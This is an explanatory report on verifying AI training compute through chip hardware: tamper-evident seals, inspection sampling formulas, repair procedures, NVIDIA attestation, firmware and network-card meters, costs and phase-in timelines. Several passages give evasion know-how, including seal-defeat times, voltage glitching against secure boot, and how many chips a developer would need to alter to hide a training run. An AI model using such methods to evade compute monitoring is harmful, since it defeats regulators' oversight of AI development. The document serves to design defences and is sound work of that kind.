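NIST's *Certificate #4079* records that IBM's 4769 card reached Level 4 under the previous version of the standard. The certificate is now marked "historical" because that version has expired, not because anyone broke the card. Petrie and Aarne found that only four devices on sale in April 2025 had the top rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model.

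Giving an AI chip the same protection would be difficult. A B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a protective layer between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure has to let air or liquid through, and an attacker might use the same openings. Tamper-responsive hardware may also need a battery to keep its sensors working when the power is off. A false alarm could destroy an honest company's chip. Tamper-evident hardware avoids most of these problems.

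### Why evidence might be enough at home

Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should ensure that tampering leaves evidence, the kind of assurance international nuclear inspectors provide, rather than try to make chips tamper-proof. For a domestic regulator, the argument holds only if the company fears discovery, hiding a large run requires altering many chips, and inspectors can check a random sample.

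Fear of discovery can realistically deter an established company from tampering if the penalty is large enough, but not a start-up that is nearly bankrupt or a developer in a very close race.

The number of chips a developer must alter depends on how much computation it wants to hide. Suppose it wants to report a run of 1.47 × 10^26 operations as just under the American threshold of 10^26. If every chip does the same amount of work and the altered meters record nothing, it has to alter 32 per cent of the chips. A reading of zero would look suspicious if the chip was using a lot of power, so the developer might instead make the altered meters record half the work. It would then have to alter 64 per cent of the chips.

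A run just over the threshold is easier to hide. By altering 1 per cent of its chips, a developer could make a run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations read as 10^26, the threshold. This matters little if developers must report any reading of 9 × 10^25 or more, which allows the margin suggested earlier for meter errors. A developer would then have to alter at least a tenth of its chips to keep a run of 10^26 operations from being reported.

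The premise about numbers fails if a single flaw or key works on every chip. A firmware flaw could lower every count without disturbing the seals, so inspectors still need the firmware checks and test calculations described earlier. Each chip also needs its own signing key, because if all the chips shared one, a developer could extract it from one chip and forge every reading.

### How many chips should inspectors check?

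Shavit's formula for snapshot inspections, rearranged, also works for tampering. If a developer has altered a share f of its chips and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is

detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips has been altered, a chip the inspector picks at random has probability 1 − f of being intact, and n chips have probability (1 − f)^n of all being intact. With 1 per cent of chips altered, 300 inspections have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. With 32 per cent altered, ten inspections have about a 98 per cent chance. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 inspections work about as well for 200,000 chips as for 20,000.

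An inspector can also fail to recognise an altered chip. If the chance of recognising one is d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f × d)^n.

| Chips altered | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Detection with the sample above | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% (300 inspections) | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% (300 inspections) | 598 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% (300 inspections) | 2,995 |
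| 32% | 100% | 98% (ten inspections) | 8 |
| 32% | 50% | 83% (ten inspections) | 18 |
| 32% | 10% | 28% (ten inspections) | 93 |

Even a poor inspector who checks about a hundred chips can catch a developer that has altered a third of its chips. But the formula assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting an alteration. If a forged seal fools the inspector every time, checking 3,000 chips is no better than checking ten. The regulator should therefore send a small random sample of chips to a laboratory that can take them apart. If a tenth of the chips are altered and the laboratory always recognises the alteration, testing 29 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

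Which chips an inspector samples from can matter more than the inspector's skill. Suppose the developer with the cluster of 200,000 faster chips from earlier examples uses about 13,900 of them for 100 days to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and alters about 2,300 of those to hide a sixth of the work. The altered chips are 1.2 per cent of the cluster, so an inspector sampling from all 200,000 would need about 260 inspections for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, while an inspector sampling only from the chips declared for that run would need 17. The regulator would still want a separate sample from the other chips, in case they were doing an unreported run.

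### Chips the developer can't produce

A dishonest developer could hide a few altered chips from the inspector by reporting them lost. The regulator can make this harder by accepting reports of losses only before it announces which chips it will inspect. After the announcement, the developer would need a very good explanation for any missing chip.

The rule suggested earlier for gaps in the readings, which counts them as time at full 8-bit speed, could also cover missing chips. If 200 H100s disappeared for 100 days, the rule would add about 3.4 × 10^24 operations to the developer's total, or 3.4 per cent of the American threshold. The same chips would have performed about a fifth as many at their normal rate, so reporting chips as lost would be a poor way to hide work. However, the rule would also overstate the total of an honest developer that lost track of chips through careless record-keeping.

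### How have seals performed in tests?

Seals have performed very badly in tests. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, demonstrated 289 different attacks, at least one for each seal. All the seals failed quickly against low-tech methods, and expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones.

By 2006 Johnston's team had studied 244 seal designs closely, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. They could defeat every one, meaning that they could remove the seal and then put it back or replace it without leaving evidence that an inspector would notice. The median time to defeat a seal was 43 seconds and the average was 1.4 minutes. An extra dollar spent on a seal added about 0.3 seconds. These times are for people who had practised, and learning to carry out an attack well often took much longer than devising it.

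Using the earlier figures, a developer that wanted to hide 2 × 10^25 operations would have to open about 5,800 H100s. At 1.4 minutes each, one practised person could get past that many seals in about 135 hours, so the seals alone would be a small obstacle. Most of the work would be altering the meter underneath, particularly if it is part of the main chip. Petrie and Aarne think tampering with circuits there would probably take advanced laboratory equipment.

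Johnston's team also tested inspectors. At a conference on security seals, they asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had quickly tampered with using ordinary tools. The experts did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is very different from a sealed server, so the result doesn't provide a value of d for chips, but it does show that false alarms matter as well as misses. An inspector who guessed would recognise half the altered chips but would also flag half the intact ones, or about 150 out of 300 in an honest company's data centre.

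Johnston still considers seals worth using. About 60 per cent of his team's attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, and another 30 per cent had more complicated ones. Most of the remedies involve changing how people install and check the seals. Inspectors rarely have a genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking, and companies often dispose of used seals carelessly, which gives forgers parts to work with. Inspectors also tend to trust an electronic reader that reports a seal as good, even when the seal is visibly damaged. A compute regulator could address much of this by photographing every seal on the day of installation, collecting used seals and training its inspectors on forgeries.

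### A seal that erases its own proof

Johnston thinks the basic weakness of seals is that they store the evidence of a break-in where the intruder can erase it. He proposes a seal that starts with a secret, which he calls "anti-evidence", and destroys the secret as soon as it detects an intrusion. An intruder then has nothing to erase, and a forged seal is useless to anyone who doesn't know the secret. The chance of guessing a four-byte secret is one in 4.3 billion. His team built one such seal from parts costing less than $8.

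This method also shows whether the inspector checked the seal. Some inspectors report checking seals they never looked at, but they can't do that if they have to report the secret.

A chip's signing key could serve the same purpose. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure with a conductive mesh in its walls, whose exact electrical properties generate the key. Opening the enclosure would change those properties, and the chip could no longer sign valid readings. Every hourly reading would then also be a check for tampering, and the regulator could investigate any chip that stopped reporting. This would be much better than sampling because it would cover every chip all the time.

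Regenerating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks, so the enclosure might need active sensors as well. A skilled attacker might also be able to read the key while the chip is using it. The cooling problem also applies to the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne present as a design option.

Today's attestation is not a substitute for physical protection. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describe attacks that defeated several leading chipmakers' confidential-computing protections once the attacker had physical access to the machine. Guards at the data centre reassure a regulator less than they reassure a cloud provider's customers, because the guards work for the company under inspection.

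### Repairs give a reason to break the seal

Large clusters fail often, and technicians need to get inside the machines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 run, 419 of them unexpected. About 78 per cent of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Only three interruptions required significant manual work at the time, and automated systems handled the others, so technicians didn't necessarily open several machines a day. Software can restart a run without the faulty machine, but someone may have to repair the machine later.

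*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives newer figures from a training job on about 32,000 chips. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and again 78 per cent were related to hardware. Faults in the chip or its attached memory caused about 31 per cent. If each server holds eight chips, these rates give a rough idea of how often technicians would have to break a seal, depending on what the seal encloses.

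| What the seal encloses | Faults that would require breaking it | Average time between faults |
|---|---|---|
| One chip and its memory | A fault in the chip or memory | 30 years |
| A server with eight chips | Any hardware fault | 18 months |
| A rack with 72 chips | Any hardware fault | Two months |
| A hall with 20,000 chips | Any hardware fault | About five hours |

The estimates count one repair for every hardware interruption, which is probably too many, but leave out faults that don't interrupt training. The differences between the rows are large enough that these errors hardly matter. Sealing the chip with its memory looks like the best choice for a compute meter. Technicians could change cables, fans and power supplies without touching the seal, and when the chip failed they would replace the whole sealed unit.

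Petrie and Aarne note that larger enclosures are probably faster to design and deploy because they don't have to fit each type of chip so closely. They suggest including spare chips so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few failures. This would work better in NVIDIA's racks, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's grids of TPUs, where one failed chip makes data harder to route. But a larger enclosure gives an attacker access to many chips at once.

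### How to record a repair

A developer with enough spare servers could leave broken ones sealed until a scheduled repair day. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 servers with four more in reserve. When a server failed, the engineers replaced it with a spare and restarted from the last saved copy of the model. At the failure rates above, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have about 31 broken servers after a week, or 1.3 per cent of its servers.

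Petrie and Aarne call for maintenance rules that stop people from using repairs to disguise tampering, but don't work them out. For a sealed chip, the procedure could go like this:

1. The old chip signs a final reading, if it still can. If it can't, the regulator uses the last hourly reading.
2. The technician photographs the seal and records its number, the chip's serial number and the fault. A camera that the developer can't edit films the work.
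3. The regulator cancels the old chip's key, so that nobody can use it to sign false readings from another machine.
4. The old chip goes back to the manufacturer, which confirms the serial number and reports any signs of tampering.
5. The new chip arrives already sealed and signs a first reading before it joins the cluster.

The regulator should also compare each developer's repair rate with those of others. On the figures above, a developer with a cluster of 20,000 chips would replace about 180 in 100 days. Even if it altered every replacement, it could use them to hide at most about 6 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than 1 per cent of the American threshold. But after five years at the same rate, about 16 per cent of the fleet could be altered. Inspectors should therefore check replacement chips more often than original ones.

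### What truck recorders and shop tills suggest

Governments already rely on sealed recorders owned by the companies they regulate. In the EU, most heavy trucks carry a tachograph, which records driving time, speed and distance so police can tell whether a driver has rested. Under Regulation 165/2014, an approved workshop must inspect each tachograph at least every two years. If somebody breaks a seal for a repair, a workshop must replace the seal within seven days. Similar rules would suit compute meters, although a two-year interval would be far too long.

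Some drivers used magnets to disrupt the sensor that sent motion data to the recorder, without touching the recorder itself. The EU responded by requiring better-protected sensors and a second, independent source of motion data. A well-sealed compute meter has the same weakness if it gets its figures from software that the developer controls. A separate power meter could provide a second source of data.

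Newer tachographs also let officers check a passing truck by short-range radio for signs of a fault or manipulation. The law doesn't allow fines based on that signal alone, so officers use it to decide which trucks to stop. A regulator could treat an odd reading from a chip the same way.

Germany has required certified security modules in electronic tills since 2020, to stop shops and restaurants from deleting sales to avoid tax. The module signs and numbers each transaction, so a deleted sale leaves a gap in the sequence. Tax officers can visit without notice, and fines go up to €25,000. The module can't record a sale that nobody enters, just as a meter can't report on a chip that the regulator doesn't know about. Shops also have to issue receipts, which give customers a record that the owner can't change.

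Neither system provides a good estimate of how much tampering goes undetected, because enforcement figures include only the cases that officers find. But both systems show that many businesses can work with sealed recorders and that inspectors can tolerate imperfect ones. A fraud involving one truck or one till is much smaller than a hidden training run, so a compute regulator could justify inspecting each company far more closely.

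### When is evidence not enough?

Evidence of tampering should be enough for a licence gate that only enforces reporting, but it is not enough for one that has to stop a defiant owner.

Stolen keys are a problem even when the company fears discovery, because a thief may need to break into only one device. The most valuable keys are the regulator's, which signs licences, and the manufacturer's, which certifies chips and could let a thief pass off false chips as real. A broken seal would reveal the theft too late, so these keys should be kept in tamper-responsive hardware such as IBM's card. The manufacturer and the regulator would need only a few such devices, so this would cost far less than protecting every AI chip this way.

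Tamper evidence is also not enough to protect model weights, because a criminal or foreign spy who copies them from one machine has no reason to care about marks on the case. Protecting weights requires stronger hardware than reporting compute does, and developers have their own commercial reasons to pay for it.

If inspectors check all 300 chips in one annual visit, a developer could still alter its chips the following week and train for most of a year before anyone looked. If they spread the inspections over the year, they would check about six chips a week. If 32 per cent of the chips were altered and inspectors recognised every alteration, one week's inspections would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

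That is fast enough for a run that takes 100 days but not for the 200,000-chip cluster, which can pass the American threshold in under six days. The regulator can still penalise a false report afterwards, but it has to check for a training licence before the chips start work.

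## Which features could be in place soon, and which would take years?

A regulator could already get daily signed firmware checks from NVIDIA's two newest generations of AI chips. A signed count of operations needs a firmware update, which would probably take a year or two once NVIDIA agreed to write it. Guarantee processors built into the chips are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s.

### Four routes into a data centre

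Petrie and Aarne group the options by how a feature reaches the hardware. The times in the last two rows of the table are theirs, while those for software and a simple signed count are rougher judgements.

| Route | What it could measure | Main weakness | Who must cooperate | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Chip activity, and which code the machine loaded | The developer can run other software instead | The developer or its cloud provider | Partly available now |
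| Firmware update | Operations by number format | Auditors can't easily check code on a proprietary chip | The manufacturer | One to two years for a simple signed count |
| Added or replaced part, such as a network card | Which chips exchange data, or power use | Little view of the work inside each chip | Data-centre operators, and usually the part's maker | Two to four years if integration is easy |
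| Change to the chip itself | Operations, memory contents and data flows | No help with chips already sold | The manufacturer | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips |

### Software that runs on today's chips

Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are building software that keeps a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the server's main processor and AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start. A temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

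Developers wouldn't be forced to use this software, so a regulator would have to notice missing records. A skilled attacker with unrestricted access to the machine could probably also defeat the signatures. Petrie and Aarne still think this may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the free monitoring service described earlier, is easier to adopt. Besides chip activity, it reports power, temperature, errors and whether drivers and firmware are up to date. NVIDIA says the program on each server is open source and can't change the machine's settings. Owners can download reports that include each chip's integrity status, so a developer could already send these to a regulator. The reports would confirm which chips the developer had enrolled and what firmware those chips ran, but NVIDIA doesn't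 list a running total of operations among the readings.

### How many chips can attest together?

Attestation on NVIDIA's chips grew out of confidential computing, a mode that keeps data encrypted or otherwise shielded from whoever runs the machine. The first version, released in 2023, protected one chip at a time. NVIDIA later added a mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s, which attests the chips and the four switches between them but leaves the links unencrypted. Its B200 and B300 servers also encrypt the links, again for up to eight chips, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

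The Vera Rubin generation is meant to protect a whole rack of 72 chips. NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that shipments would begin in the autumn, and Oracle made the racks generally available to its cloud customers in October. Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), announced a conference talk on a version that covers several machines at once.

Confidential computing now covers many chips, but far fewer than a frontier run uses. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers or 278 Vera Rubin racks, and the regulator would have to combine all their reports. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Blackwell systems, found that even within a single server, attestation can't yet cover the switches' routing tables or the program that configures the links between chips. A set of valid reports therefore doesn't prove which chips were working together.

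According to Nertney and Gilson, the industry has yet to solve the related problem of tying separate components into one trusted system. Without this, a genuine chip elsewhere could respond in place of the one under inspection. They also point to inconsistent implementations and missing standards for what a verifier should accept.

A smaller difficulty is that a compute meter has to sign readings throughout the run, while confidential workloads typically go through attestation once, at the start. Fleet Intelligence already repeats its integrity checks daily, so more frequent reports look like a modest extension.

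### Firmware updates

NVIDIA has added security features to chips after selling them. According to its release notes, one driver supported confidential computing on the B200 with a single chip per protected machine. A later driver raised that to eight, as a user confirmed in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The eight-chip mode for the H100 also needed only a new driver and new firmware.

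A firmware update could also add a signed operation count, but only NVIDIA can supply it, since its chips reject firmware that the company hasn't signed. If NVIDIA refuses, a regulator could turn to the manufacturers of a few other server components that run their own firmware, though none of those components can measure the arithmetic as well.

The conflict between metering and confidential computing would have to be resolved first. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that NVIDIA designed its profiling tools to stop tracing the chip's work in confidential mode, because detailed measurements could leak what the mode protects. A meter that depended on those tools would fail on the best-protected machines. NVIDIA would have to let the firmware release a coarse total while keeping the finer detail private, which seems feasible for an hourly figure.

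Firmware also has a known physical weakness. An attacker can replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage exactly when secure boot checks its signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Chips can defend against this by repeating important steps and comparing the results.

### Network cards and other added parts

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Current cards have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and some data-centre operators already choose their own. Amazon, for example, uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers, and has fitted its own network cards to NVIDIA's 72-chip racks.

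The card handles traffic between racks but misses most traffic within a rack, where chips mostly communicate over NVIDIA's separate fast links. For a compute threshold, this gap is fairly small. At 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, a rack of 72 B200s performs about 1.1 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, roughly 1 per cent of the American threshold. A run above that threshold therefore has to use many racks and send data through the cards. The cards could show which racks took part, but the operation count would still have to come from the chips.

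Large cloud companies have their own systems for configuring and encrypting their networks, and replacing those systems would be expensive. Using the server-management module would be less disruptive, because this plug-in card already has access to power readings and operators can swap it without changing the motherboard. But it sits off the main data path, which makes its readings easier to falsify.

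Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to combine existing confidential computing with a custom network card that serves a whole server or a small group of them. Locks, seals and cameras would provide most of the physical protection. They note that nobody has written tamper-protection standards suited to AI chips, so a regulator that wanted to require such protection would first need those standards.

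### Why built-in hardware takes so long

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the changeover to chips with the feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin active work. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the feature to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years, a figure from Epoch AI's research, for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development. If work began in January 2027, the changeover would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034.

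Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years of development and another four years for the chips to spread, or 5.5 to eight years in all. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because Aarne worked on both estimates.

The second part of Petrie and Aarne's figure doesn't quite fit a fixed legal threshold, because chips too slow to compete at the frontier may still be fast enough for an illegal training run. About 32,500 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and they will still be able to in 2032. Older chips matter under such a threshold until their owners scrap them or no longer have enough of them to reach it.

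### Will anything be ready by 2027?

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, so that the data centres planned for the rest of the decade would include the features. By their own figures, built-in hardware could not have met that goal, since even 3.7 years from April 2025 runs to the end of 2028. The firmware and add-on routes might have met it. They would have taken two to four years, finishing between April 2027 and April 2029, if a well-funded project had started at once and integration had been easy.

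The only prototype of a guarantee processor they mention measures power. A year later, Ansari still put on-chip metering in his "requires R&D" category, which covers plausible ideas without working prototypes. Since then, nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a guarantee processor that counts a frontier chip's operations. The full design will almost certainly not be ready in 2027. A partial version, made from attestation, monitoring software and perhaps a firmware counter, could still be in use that year if a manufacturer wanted it.

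### When the developer designs the chip

Google trains its models on its own TPUs, and Amazon also designs AI chips, but much less is public about attestation on these chips than on NVIDIA's. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) mentions that Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres. Those checks reassure Google, but a regulator needs evidence Google couldn't have altered.

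A developer that designs its own chips may control the metering firmware, as Volkswagen controlled its emissions software. It may also issue the certificates that identify genuine chips and run the service that checks them. A valid attestation would then show only that the chip runs code the developer approved. The list of chips is also less reliable, because there may be no outside seller whose records the regulator can compare with the developer's. The regulator would have to use the factory's production records instead.

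One remedy is to require several parties to sign an update before it takes effect, as Petrie and Aarne describe. A chip could then reject any metering firmware that an independent laboratory has not signed. The developer would still design the circuit that enforces this rule, so the laboratory would need to examine the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest open-source designs for the guarantee processor, which would make that comparison easier.

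Putting the meter outside the chip is quicker, provided a company other than the chip's designer makes the part that holds it. Amazon designs its own network cards as well as its own chips, so a meter in one of those cards would not be very independent. A power meter owned by the regulator would be more independent, although it measures compute poorly.

A law requiring a signed count could take effect quickly for a company that designs its own chips, because the company controls the chip, the firmware and the data centre and needs no other company's cooperation. Outside review would be the hard part. A company that rents TPUs from Google is more like an ordinary cloud customer, since it controls neither the meter nor the data centre.

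### What would the features cost?

As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers would tolerate a 1 to 2 per cent increase in cost in typical scenarios, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. They put a project to build a complete working system at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts add up to at least 52 to 92 person-years:

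- 2 to 10 for a tamper-evident enclosure;
- 12 to 44 for studying existing network cards and designing a guarantee processor;
- about 24 for an accurate record of every operation;
- 14 or more for checking those records automatically.

A domestic regulator that can demand a company's files could do without most of the last two, which exist largely to keep secrets from the verifier.

Development costs per chip are small when spread over many chips. A development cost of $100 million spread over a million chips is $100 per chip. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that adds 0.25 per cent, while even the 5 per cent tolerance would allow $2,000 per chip.

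Lost performance can cost far more. On a server with eight B200s, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured a 10 to 13 per cent penalty for training in confidential mode, all of it from encrypted communication between chips. Well-configured systems serving users lost about 1 to 3 per cent. To make up the training loss, the developer with 20,000 chips would need another 2,200 to 3,000, costing $90 million to $120 million at the same assumed price. The study didn't measure traffic between servers, so the penalty for a large run could be higher.

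That is at least twice what Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept under regulation. It also suggests that their estimate for encrypting the links between H100s, about 3 per cent of each chip's computing power, understates the loss in training speed. A reporting rule should therefore require signed readings but not confidential mode during training. NVIDIA seems to be moving in a compatible direction, since Nertney and Gilson describe Fleet Intelligence as one of several new uses of attestation beyond confidential computing.

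### What to do about chips already in use

A rule that covered only future chips would miss large clusters of existing chips for years, because new generations enter data centres gradually. NVIDIA expected Vera Rubin to provide about 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the first quarter of shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell chips. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 Blackwell B200s would reach 10^26 operations in about 13 days.

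Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip had a meter, chips without one would provide 43 per cent of the total after a year, 19 per cent after two years and 8 per cent after three. Their share would fall more slowly if growth were slower. The unmetered chips would still exist, because their share falls only as the total grows.

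A law could treat each generation according to the evidence it can supply.

| Chips | Signed evidence available now | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and older | None through NVIDIA's confidential computing | Declaration only, except for very large fleets |
| H100 and H200 | Firmware reports on request, but no Fleet Intelligence attestation | Declaration and more frequent audits, until a firmware meter exists |
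| Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Daily firmware checks through Fleet Intelligence | Daily checks at once, and a firmware meter by a fixed date |
| Chips designed after the law passes | Whatever the law requires | A meter from the factory |

The A100 hardly matters for the American threshold, because reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 103,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation.

For the H100 and later chips, the declaration should list serial numbers and locations, and the regulator should count any unmetered chip as training at full speed unless the developer shows otherwise. At 16-bit speed, the regulator would count about two and a half times the operations that the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example performed, giving their owner a good reason to install a meter as soon as one existed. These rules are less necessary for chips rented from an independent cloud provider, because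 the provider's records already limit what the customer can claim.

Audits of unmetered chips have to concentrate on checking operators' claims that the chips were only serving users. Inspectors could visit the data halls that hold these chips more often and install the regulator's power meters there first.

A phase-in date would be safer if it applied to the use of chips rather than their sale, because a developer could stockpile unmetered chips before a sales deadline. After, say, 2031, nobody could carry out a training run above the threshold on chips without a meter, regardless of when they bought them. Owners could still use older chips to serve customers or run small experiments, as many of them probably would anyway.
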